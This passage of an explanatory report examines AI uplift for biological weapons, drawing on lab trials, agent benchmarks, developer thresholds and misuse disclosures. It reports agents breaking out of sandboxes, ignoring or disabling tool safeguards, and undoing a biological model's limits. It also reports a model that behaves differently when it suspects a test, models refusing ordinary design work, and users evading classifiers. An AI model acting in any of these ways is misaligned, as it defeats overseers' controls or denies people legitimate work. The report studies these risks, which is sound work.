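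The models often did better alone than when people used them. On one molecular biology test, AI systems alone scored 49%, human experts 33% and beginners with AI 25%. Presumably the beginners sometimes overruled a correct answer or asked the model a worse question than the one on the test. Trials with people can therefore make a model look less capable than it is. But the combined score of person and model is the relevant measure of the threat from an untrained person, at least until that person learns to rely on the model.

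AI gave no advantage on the test of long virology problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so no one had to search for it. If so, much of AI's benefit on the other tests may have come from finding information rather than reasoning about it.

Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the safeguards barely impede misuse. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with AI help, objects that most of the questions were too harmless to trigger a safeguard. The objection seems right, because harmless questions rarely lead to refusals, and the more sensitive long virology problems did produce some.

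The organisers of these trials also had to decide what was safe to publish. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their paper could be an attention hazard, because readers would learn from it that AI can stand in for some expertise. They published the overall results and left out operational detail. Active Site's advisory board of outside experts weighed the risks and approved publication. The board included a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body that helped pay for the trial.

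### Why the bench and the screen disagree

Both large studies used models from about the same time, so the models' age can't explain why AI helped so much more on computer tasks. The kind of work probably explains most of the difference.

Test questions are well formed and usually written by an expert, and a beginner can copy them straight into a chatbot. In a laboratory, he has to come up with the question himself. He sees a cloudy liquid or an empty dish and has to work out which of the last fifteen things he did to ask about. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models were much worse at handling poor questions than the 2026 models are.

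Mistakes also do more damage in the laboratory than on a test, where each question is separate. A wrong choice early in an experiment can ruin a sample needed days later, and the person may never discover which choice it was. If a procedure has ten steps and a beginner has a 75% chance of getting each one right, he will complete it about 6% of the time. If AI raised his chance at every step to 80%, he would complete it about 11% of the time. An improvement too small to notice at any one step would almost double his overall success rate, but a trial the size of Active Site's would probably not detect the difference.

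Some knowledge is also hard to convey in text. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask why an experiment looks wrong. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident in their chatbots, while the internet group became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them.

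Laboratory trials don't measure the danger directly, so their results aren't enough to show that computer tests exaggerate it. Active Site's trial made the work easier in some ways than it would be for a real attacker. It supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and let people practise parts of the work separately. An attacker would have to arrange all of that and then join the parts together, probably in secret. He would also normally face safety classifiers, which the trial switched off. But the trial also imposed limits that an attacker wouldn't face. He could take longer than eight weeks, study at home, recruit a friend who knows some biology and choose when to work. The trial's researchers say their figures shouldn't be used as an estimate of the worst case.

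According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, but few researchers had studied whether high test scores carry over to laboratory work.

### Newer models and the next trials

The models in all these laboratory trials are now old. Rodriguez and colleagues compared them with models from 2026 and found that the newer ones no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants. They expect a new trial could find a larger benefit. That inference is reasonable but untested, because the comparison covered the models' answers and not whether beginners could use them. The newer models also have weaknesses. In a company's own test by Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, the best of them, working alone, met only about 40% of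 the criteria for choosing a laboratory's next experiment.

After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected slow progress. They predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had been too optimistic about AI the first time and may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues point out that AI has tended to score higher on written tests than most forecasters expected. A trial with 76 people in each group could not reliably distinguish 7% from 11%, so a repeat would need more participants, easier tasks or a measure that gives credit for partial progress.

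One of the trial's organisers described what he learned from it in a piece for METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. His first lesson is that a good trial takes months, while a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. He proposes that researchers run large trials about twice a year and use them to check the quicker tests that companies can apply to every model.

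The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the costs he gives for two well-known sets of written biology questions ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). Most of the cost is fixed, so testing another model at the same time adds little. Skilled organisers are harder to find than money, and four people spent more than a year on this trial. Trials with experts will be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. He wants people to start on them now because the Active Site trial directly tested only how AI affects novices.

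He is unsure whether laboratory trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the lab. Beginners may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and other people may take months to build tools that make it more useful. An eight-week trial would miss both improvements.

He also thinks companies should build their safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because a good classifier takes months to develop. Under his plan for two trials a year, a trial might find that a model already in use gives novices a serious benefit. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can then tighten the safeguards, though the public will have faced a higher risk for a few months. For an open model, the evidence would have to come before the release.

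## What AI agents can do in biological work, and for whom

The volunteers in these trials had to act on a chatbot's advice themselves, and many went wrong at that point. An AI agent can take that step itself and check the result. This should help most with computer work, where chatbots had already made the largest difference. It is less clear how much agents help once the work involves living material, and whether beginners or experts gain more.

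### What changes when a model acts

An agent can do much of the work of running specialist biological software, such as preparing data and writing short scripts. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, points out that a model can widen access to biology just by reducing the expertise people need to use what already exists, even if it doesn't advance the field.

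An agent can also test its own work and revise it. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent has a 60% chance of getting each one right. With one attempt at each step, it will finish the task about 0.6% of the time. If it notices when a step has failed and can try each step up to three times, its chance per step rises to about 94%, and it will finish about 52% of the time. This improvement requires no extra knowledge of biology, but it disappears if the agent can't tell when a step has failed. A faulty program usually produces an error message within seconds, while a faulty experiment may look fine for days.

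Scaffolding, the software around a model, lets it plan, call on other programs and act on the results. Chan and colleagues note that scaffolding can make an agent more capable than the same model used as a chatbot. It can also lead an agent to give help that the model alone would have refused. A company that tests only the chatbot may therefore underestimate how capable the agent is and how likely it is to give harmful help.

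### Agents against biologists

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models, working as agents, with trained biologists. The biologists had doctorates or equivalent industry experience, along with at least one year of practical molecular biology and two years of programming. They had up to five hours for each task, couldn't use AI and earned $200 for each task they finished. They spent 175 hours in total.

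The three tasks were to solve an ordinary design problem, program a laboratory robot, and get round a safeguard. Each agent attempted each task ten times. A computer program marked the answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit for each requirement met.

| Task | Biologists' average | Lowest-scoring agent | Highest-scoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design problem | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Programming a robot | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
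| Getting round a safeguard | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

Liu and colleagues think the agents did best where published instructions exist and worst where the problem called for a new idea. They report that every agent beat the median biologist on all three tasks, but for the safeguard task this is based on only four models. Three of the others refused every attempt and a fourth refused more than nine in ten, although the researchers had worded the task to hide its purpose. The scores exclude refusals, so they measure only what an agent can do when it doesn't refuse. Three models also refused more than half of their attempts at the design problem, a kind of work scientists do every day for harmless reasons.

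The biologists could probably have done better. They would normally solve the design problem with a dedicated program or by hand, but here they had to write code, and several lost marks through programming mistakes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future tests let people use their usual tools. The biologists' results also varied widely, and at least one of the twelve who attempted the design problem equalled the best agent.

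Liu and colleagues tested only the robot task in a real laboratory. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions for a commercial kit and photographs of the robot's work surface, and asked it to write the program for a standard, harmless DNA procedure. A human assistant told the model where the materials were, ran its programs and passed back any error messages word for word. The procedure worked in all three experiments, but the true success rate is uncertain because a system that succeeds only 37% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

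The model did better on the real robot than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because the model didn't always check its work in simulation, whereas on the real robot the assistant kept returning errors until the program ran. If they are right, the low simulated scores partly reflect unchecked work, which developers may find easier to fix than missing knowledge.

None of these scores converts easily into a chance of success. On a task with five equally weighted requirements, an agent that always meets four averages 0.8 and may never produce anything usable. One that meets all five in eight attempts out of ten, and none in the other two, also averages 0.8, but most of its work is usable.

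The three tasks correspond to steps on a possible path to misuse, but they leave out many other steps, including most of the physical work. Liu and colleagues tested agents working alone, so the results don't show how much better a person does with one. A secretive group without a computational biologist might benefit a good deal, since it would have one fewer person to recruit and trust. A group that already has a design but can't make it work in the laboratory would gain very little from the same agent.

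### More people, and more productive experts

In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that agents able to write and run code blur Sandbrink's distinction, because they both widen access and help experts do more. A less experienced person can ask an agent to run a biological design tool, and an expert can use an agent to try far more designs than before. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published the essay in April 2026 as the authors' own view.

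Righetti and colleagues say that agents can also alter design tools and build new ones. They tried one such alteration. The makers of an openly available biological model had limited what it could do with viruses that infect people. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to undo part of that limit. This took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused or asked what the work was for. Black, an expert, had earlier spent several weeks on a similar project.

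The contrast is less striking than it sounds, because Lukosiute could draw on published code that didn't exist when Black did the work, and nobody attempted the same task without an agent for comparison. The altered model improved clearly on familiar material, but its improvement on material held back for testing could have been due to chance (p = 0.10). Righetti and colleagues think the altered model poses little risk because better public models already exist, and they chose the task partly for that reason. Even so, developers can't rely much longer on the coding being too hard for most people.

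Building a dangerous new tool would also take data. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 now. The public database it learned from took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. An agent can make the engineering cheaper, but it can't supply the results of experiments that nobody has done. Where the data is already public, though, an attacker doesn't have to produce it. Righetti and colleagues suspect that data is a strong bottleneck, but they expect this to vary between biological problems in ways that are hard to predict. That uncertainty strengthens the case for restricting a small amount of new pathogen data before anyone releases it.

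The engineering does seem to be getting easier. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, Anthropic's announcement of two models, claims that Mythos 5, with only high-level guidance from people, trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. Anthropic hadn't yet published the results, and the claim concerns general skill at building models, so it is only indirect evidence about dangerous biology.

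The Frontier Model Forum published its brief on 31 July 2026, after consulting experts at its member companies and elsewhere. It warns that agents and biological tools may create greater risks together than either does alone. A company could test its agent and a university could test its design tool, and both might miss what the two can do together. Like Righetti and colleagues, the forum expects agents to lower the barriers for non-experts and increase the maximum harm experts could cause. It adds that future agents may carry out parts of the work with little human involvement and become harder to detect or stop.

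Most of the brief describes what agents "may" or "could" do, so it is more useful as a list of things to test than as evidence. But it cites a June 2026 RAND assessment in which agents handled the early stages of choosing and running biological tools. It also cites later RAND experiments suggesting that safeguards built into a tool won't be enough on their own, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

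People with some training probably gain the most from agents at present. Lukosiute already knew how to work with AI models, and the researchers who set the ABC-Bench tasks knew what a correct answer looked like. A complete beginner would have to choose a sensible goal, notice if the agent had misunderstood it and then do the physical work. The people Anthropic said it had blocked in September 2026 were also scientists, according to CBS News. But this advantage could shrink as agents get better at checking their own work, because users would have fewer mistakes to catch.

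### Whether an agent could direct the work

An agent that plans experiments still needs people or machines to carry them out. The simplest option is to use people, as the CRISPR-GPT project did. Righetti and colleagues see other early examples of AI leading the design while people do the laboratory work.

AI agents can also use robots to do lab work. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, which combines AI agents with a two-armed robot. It wrote its own procedures, checked for errors and grew cells about as well as people do by hand. Many of the beginners in Active Site's trial never managed that. Another system, Coscientist, used GPT-4 to design chemical reactions, run them on automated equipment and improve them. Researchers have also built systems that design proteins, make and test them, and use the results to choose the next designs.

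These projects weaken the claim that practical skill can exist only in people. They are weaker evidence that a terrorist could do without skilled people, because the agent needed a well-equipped laboratory that already existed. A group without one might try to use a cloud laboratory, a company that runs experiments for remote customers. The company could then question the customer, which is why Righetti and colleagues want governments to oversee these businesses and require DNA companies to screen orders. They expect such checks, made when a digital design becomes physical, to hold up better against agents than purely digital safeguards.

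An agent might also do something dangerous that nobody asked for. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* argues that an agent with a permitted goal could reach a dangerous plan through a series of harmless-looking steps, such as finding a paper, querying a database and writing a script. It therefore recommends that supervisors follow the whole plan and record each tool the agent uses and each extra permission it requests. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that monitoring designed for chatbots could miss signs spread over many actions. But closer monitoring would also cover a lot of ordinary science, and the article concedes that false alarms could hinder legitimate research and drive it to places with less oversight.

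Anthropic has tested how often its models break out of a sandbox, a closed test environment that it had deliberately weakened. It gave them more than 1,800 problems, most of which they could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

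That is a large improvement, but it may not carry over to real use. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Breaking out of a sandbox is also only a rough guide to how an agent would behave in a laboratory, but it does show that a model can cross a boundary in pursuit of an ordinary goal, without intending harm.

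There is still no public record of an AI agent starting or running a weapons effort on its own. In the legitimate research, people chose the goals and provided the laboratories.

### How developers rate their own models

OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent a precautionary "High" rating in July 2025, in effect treating its own uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's report on the agent refers to tasks from ABC-Bench.

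Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from leading universities. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

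The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that before 26 May 2026, the novel-weapons threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" such groups. Anthropic (2026) said it changed the wording to match the threat more closely. The new test is harder to meet. Suppose a team has a 2% chance of success alone, a 20% chance with an AI model and a 60% chance with a leading specialist. The model would make success ten times as likely, which is surely significant help, but it wouldn't replace the specialist.

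In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that its best model couldn't yet help well-resourced groups to make novel weapons. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could significantly help such groups if it ran without safeguards. On a plain reading, Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, but Anthropic judged that it hadn't crossed the reworded one.

| Date | Model | Anthropic's judgement on novel weapons |
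|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No help yet to well-resourced groups |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Below the reworded threshold, but a "much less clear judgment" than before |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Below the threshold, "with some uncertainty" |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below the threshold |

The new wording is defensible. If a few hundred specialists are the main obstacle, a company should want to know when a model can do their job, whereas "significant help" might describe any good research assistant. The new wording is also broader in one respect, since the current policy includes weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19, while the February report described weapons that could do far more. But people are likely to doubt a company's reasons if it redefines a threshold just before one of its models would have crossed it.

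The rewording probably made less practical difference than it might seem. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an online essay, notes that Anthropic added protections against novel weapons to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, despite having judged that both models fell short of CB-2. The essay proposes intermediate warning levels based on whether a model makes a particular bottleneck easier to overcome. Such levels would suit the evidence on agents, which so far mostly shows help with individual steps.

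The latest judgement, on Mythos 5.2, relies partly on exercises in which teams worked on harmless research problems. The blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model. For reports produced with Opus 5.5, the estimate was 8.4 days. In each of two scenarios, at least 13 of the 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. These are estimates and opinions, since no group did the work without AI. None of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing the literature and analysing data, but it often overestimated how new an idea was and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

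Those results fit a model that saves experts a lot of time without replacing the best of them. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 belongs below the threshold, but complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what result would have put it above. Reed and colleagues made a similar complaint about three companies' reports in 2025. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that Anthropic's judgement on the previous model depended mostly on labour-intensive exercises with people. These exercises are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat, but they come closer than automated tests to showing what a capable team could do with the model, which is the question that matters.

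Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to the less restricted Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable's safeguards block most biology research tasks. Help Net Security reports about 40% fewer biology blocks than with the previous version, but Anthropic says the protection is just as strong as before.

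It is hard to loosen safeguards on useful biology without letting more harmful work through, because the two can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic worries most there about sophisticated groups, including states, that know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

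Safeguards also have to be switched on. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run on conversations between its models and the contractors who helped to train them. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even a low-skilled attacker. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It still raised its estimate of the risk that its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said it now considered it more likely that there were other gaps it didn't know about.

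## What one developer found in real use, and what it withheld

Anthropic's search of its contractors' conversations covered people whom outside vendors had at least vetted. In September 2026, the company published *Detecting and Countering Misuse of AI*, a report on what it had found among its other users. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and is mostly about subjects such as hacking, propaganda, fraud and surveillance, but one section describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could have supported a weapons programme.

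A trial can show what people can do with a model but, as Anthropic points out, not whether anyone would use it to develop a weapon. Evidence from real use comes closer to showing that, because users chose their own projects.

### The five cases

Three of the cases concerned viruses, and two concerned toxins and venoms, which can't spread from person to person. The users were either working scientists or businesses that sold scientists access to Claude. According to Anthropic, the users bypassed controls meant to block people in countries where it doesn't offer its models, and tried to obscure the purpose of their research.

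| User | Help from Claude | Safety classifier | Anthropic's estimate of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military ties | Software for the platform and, later, editing of research write-ups | Blocked a grant application | None given |
| A researcher at a credible institution | Several weeks of planning, data analysis and writing | Kept the work on weaker models | Limited, mainly clerical |
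| A reseller's customer, applying on behalf of a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application | Did not block it | None given |
| A state-supported researcher studying venoms | A database and design software | Mostly did not intervene | None given |
| A researcher on a national programme studying toxins | Computational work and progress reports | Mostly did not intervene | None given |

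Anthropic gives the most detail about how it found the platform. In May 2026, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's staff found that combination worrying enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application. They found that many of the platform's customers were virologists. Anthropic says much less about how it found the other four cases, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would catch most users like these or was lucky to catch five.

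Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the platform case, it also told governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit write-ups of the same research. Anthropic nevertheless announced on X that "We disrupted every operation in the report", in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026). That is true if "disrupted" means interrupted, but many readers will have taken it to mean stopped.

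Many of the headlines used the word "blocked", which is also misleading. In four of the five cases, Claude did much of what the user wanted before the ban. Anthropic banned the two researchers who worked on venoms and toxins for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country might have kept their account.

The classifier let those two projects through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The researchers were studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably tell whether a skilled user intends to make a medicine or a poison, so the company should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to people it has vetted.

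### How much Claude helped

Anthropic estimated uplift only for the researcher who used weaker models. It described the help as mainly clerical, but the help it listed included study design, which isn't obviously clerical. The estimate rests on the company's reading of the conversations. Nobody compared the researcher's progress with that of a similar scientist who had no AI.

The completed grant application is harder to dismiss. Opus 5, a far more capable model, drafted all of it in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. Anthropic didn't estimate how much this helped the applicant. If the application would otherwise have taken a month to write and the research itself would take three years, Claude would have shortened the whole effort by less than 3%. It would have contributed far more if the applicant could not have thought of the hypothesis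 alone, but a specialist with access to a high-containment laboratory may already have had plenty of ideas.

These users were very different from the beginners in Active Site's trial. Several apparently had training, colleagues and a laboratory, so a lack of manual skill was probably not their main obstacle. Their cases give some support to biosecurity writers who worry more about experts than novices. The cases also show that such people want to use American AI models, which is unsurprising because scientists everywhere do.

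### Thirty-five research efforts

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. It described most of them as ordinary civilian science but thought some had notable dual-use potential. If "most" means more than half, Anthropic saw that potential in at most about 17 of them, and the real number could be much lower. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company didn't give the number.

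The count depends on whom Anthropic chose to examine. Anthropic didn't explain how it linked users to these institutions, and it gave no figure for similar research in friendlier countries. Multiplying 35 by twelve wouldn't give a yearly total, because that would count a year-long project twelve times.

Scripps News, carrying a CNN story, reported that Anthropic had identified about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity", but that phrase describes only some of them. The mistake makes the finding sound much more alarming.

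### What the cases can't show about intent

Anthropic claimed that state-linked groups were using its models for significant dual-use research while evading its controls, often knowing that the work was dual-use. It did not claim that any of the scientists meant to cause harm, and it stated that the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude.

Koblentz thought it was impossible to say whether the work had any connection to a weapons programme. He told Gounder that all the pathogens Anthropic discussed are current threats to public health somewhere, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The involvement of a military institute is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because the American armed forces also study infectious diseases to protect their troops. To judge a project, he would want to know about the researcher's earlier publications, the institution,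 the source of funding and whether the country had an active weapons programme.

He was also unsure what to make of the secrecy. It can indicate a weapons programme, but it can equally mean that scientists want the best tools for their careers and can't get them openly. A second specialist, whom Gounder did not name, thought the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their American and European counterparts.

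Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred scientists using Claude from a blocked country works on weapons. All hundred must hide their location to use Claude, so the hiding doesn't help an investigator identify the one working on weapons. Deliberate vagueness about the substance under study, which Anthropic found in the toxin case, is more informative. If scientists working on weapons were six times as likely as the others to be vague, the chance that a vague researcher was one of them would rise from 1% to about 6%. The investigator would have good reason to look further, but if she accused every vague researcher, she would be wrong about 94% of the time.

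Anthropic replies that a scientist's intentions may not settle the matter. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic science or defence. An honest person could therefore be serving a weapons programme without knowing it.

But this reply makes innocence almost impossible to establish from a conversation. Anthropic also argues that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, while sophisticated ones make their work look beneficial. If both are true, an investigator who sees nothing wrong in a chat learns very little. She would need the kind of outside evidence Koblentz listed, and a company that sees only what people type into its product may not have it.

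### How the press told it

Many headlines left out this uncertainty. Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) presented as fact something Anthropic had declined to assert. Leong's headline referred to attempts to build biological weapons. Elgan's *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (2026) went furthest, although in the article itself he wrote of "attempts to develop" such weapons. The Western Journal's headline was about chemical weapons.

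The articles were often more careful than their headlines. Volz opens his New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, with "several potential plots" but explains in the next paragraph that Anthropic couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate. He also quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation". Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) reported both the low estimate of uplift and the platform operator's return.

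Anthropic is partly to blame. It put the five cases in a report about misuse, alongside spyware vendors and romance scams, and used the word "actors" for both scientists and criminals. A journalist on a deadline could easily take "bad actors" from the rest of the report and apply it to the biology section.

Some of the strongest language came from people Anthropic had consulted. Andrew Weber, a former American defence official who reviewed the report before its release, told the New York Times that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also reviewed it and saw real-world evidence of "bad actors". Weber believes Russia, China and North Korea still develop banned weapons, and he may know a lot about those programmes. But the Times article doesn't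 say that either reviewer saw the underlying conversations, and neither gives evidence connecting these scientists to a weapon.

Exaggerated headlines could do harm. If Sandbrink is right that people are drawn to weapons that merely look easy to make, a headline about rogue groups already making them with chatbots would probably tempt more people than Anthropic's account of virologists getting help with grant applications.

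### What Anthropic published and kept back

Anthropic had to give enough detail to show why the cases worried it, without publishing accusations it couldn't prove. These were its main choices:

| Detail | What Anthropic did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Names of scientists and institutions | Withheld them | Identification could expose people to harm |
| Countries | Withheld them | No separate reason |
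| Biological agents and research techniques | Announced that it was withholding specifics, but named the virus or group of viruses in three cases | No separate reason |
| Types of institution, kinds of help and models used | Published them | To start a discussion with industry and governments |
| Users' workarounds and the classifier's limits | Described them in general terms | The same |
| Number of dual-use projects among the 35 | Did not give it | None |

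Anthropic's decision on biological agents is the hardest to reconcile with what it published. It presumably meant to withhold the exact strains, genes and toxins. But it also described what several of the projects were trying to achieve, and specialists may be able to guess the laboratory from an unusual topic, a type of institution and a date, even if the public cannot.

Press accounts gave three different reasons for withholding the names. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* (2026) gave the company's own reason, that exposure could harm the people involved. Volz wrote that it was partly because Anthropic was unsure of those people's aims, which is close to the company's account, since Anthropic mentioned that uncertainty in the same sentence as its reason. Leong wrote that exposure might jeopardise legitimate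 research, which is a sensible concern but not the one Anthropic stated.

Anthropic withheld the institutions' names to be fair to people who may have done nothing wrong. The names would be useless to somebody trying to make a weapon. The case for leaving out strains and techniques is different, because those details might help an attacker even if every scientist in the report was innocent.

If an innocent researcher were named, foreign partners might end their collaborations, journals might hesitate to publish their papers, and a government might refuse them a visa. The researcher's own government could be a greater threat. Anthropic observes that some users inadvertently disclosed secrets to Claude, and an authoritarian state might punish a scientist for that. A later correction would undo little of this harm. Naming a country would also hint that it had broken the Biological Weapons Convention,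 which is a grave charge to base on chat records.

But leaving out the countries spreads suspicion more widely. Gounder notes that Anthropic blocks Claude in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among other places. A reader who knows that may become a little more suspicious of every virologist in those four countries, though nearly all of them had nothing to do with these cases.

Anthropic's decision to withhold details hinders outside reviewers most. Koblentz would examine publication records, institutions and funding, but Anthropic withheld some of this information, and a reviewer would need the names to find the rest. So neither he nor anyone else who has only the public report can say whether the company was right to be worried. Governments received some of the findings and could make their own assessment, but the public might never hear what they concluded.

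Anthropic could, at little risk, have said how many of the 35 efforts it considered dual-use, how many suspicious accounts it had investigated and cleared, and whether independent biologists had read the conversations and agreed with its judgements. Readers should draw very different conclusions if it cleared two of 20 accounts than if it cleared 1,995 of 2,000. Publishing these figures wouldn't identify a scientist or help anyone with laboratory work.

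### Anthropic's interest in the story

ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions that the company planned to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that its report came out two days after one of its researchers resigned over safety. A report about catching dangerous users could reassure investors and politicians at a useful moment. The timing proves little, though, because the report covered nine months of activity and had outside reviewers, so it was probably in preparation well before the resignation.

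The report's recommendations also suit Anthropic's business. Anthropic argues for vetting users who want advanced biological help and for keeping enough data to detect misuse, and it already sells its Mythos models only to approved organisations. The report also portrays some competitors' models as more permissive than Claude. Readers should allow for this commercial interest when judging the report.

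The company admitted that the platform's operator had returned within days, that Claude had written much of the code for a feature meant to get around Claude's own refusals, and that two of the researchers had worked largely without interference. It could easily have left these facts out, so including them makes the report more credible. But they also strengthen the company's argument for vetting users, so disclosing them wasn't purely against its interest.

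### What other developers have disclosed

Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared evidence of this kind of misuse before. That claim was already doubtful when the report appeared. Google Threat Intelligence Group had published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) two days earlier. On the same day, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026), Google disclosed that someone had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents.

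That user asked outright for a weapon, so the aim was clear, but someone who asks so bluntly is unlikely to be running a competent programme. The scientists in Anthropic's cases were capable, but their purpose was unclear. Neither company has described a user who was plainly both capable and malicious.

Public knowledge of users asking ChatGPT about bioweapons and poisons comes mostly from a Wall Street Journal investigation published in July 2026, which relied partly on current and former employees of AI companies. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the investigation and notes that OpenAI said most of the requests concerned poisons, but doesn't make clear exactly how OpenAI detected them. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some users received instructions that employees thought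 a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't report any of the incidents to the authorities, and the law didn't require it to.

These users sound more like the novices in the trials, but the figures are little help in estimating how many of them were dangerous. Hundreds of people is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. Some were presumably curious, some were perhaps writing thrillers, and a few may have intended harm.

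Nobody can yet combine the three companies' disclosures into an estimate of how common misuse is, because Google described a request, the Journal's sources counted users, and Anthropic chose five of its most notable cases. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them, but stressed that it had done so voluntarily. As Gounder points out, no American law required the company to build the classifier or release the report. A competitor that found similar cases could keep them private and avoid a week of news coverage about bioweapons.

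## Has publication helped attackers before?

Such news coverage worries advocates of restraint because at least one terrorist leader wrote privately that Western warnings had given his group the idea. Advocates of openness can answer that scientists have published several frightening papers and no known attack has followed. Each side has a point, but this history is weaker evidence than either tends to assume.

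### What al-Zawahiri wrote

Somebody stole two computers from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul in November 2001, the night before the city fell to the Northern Alliance. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought them for $1,100. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one of them, according to Cullison's account in The Atlantic, which ArtsJournal (2004) quotes.

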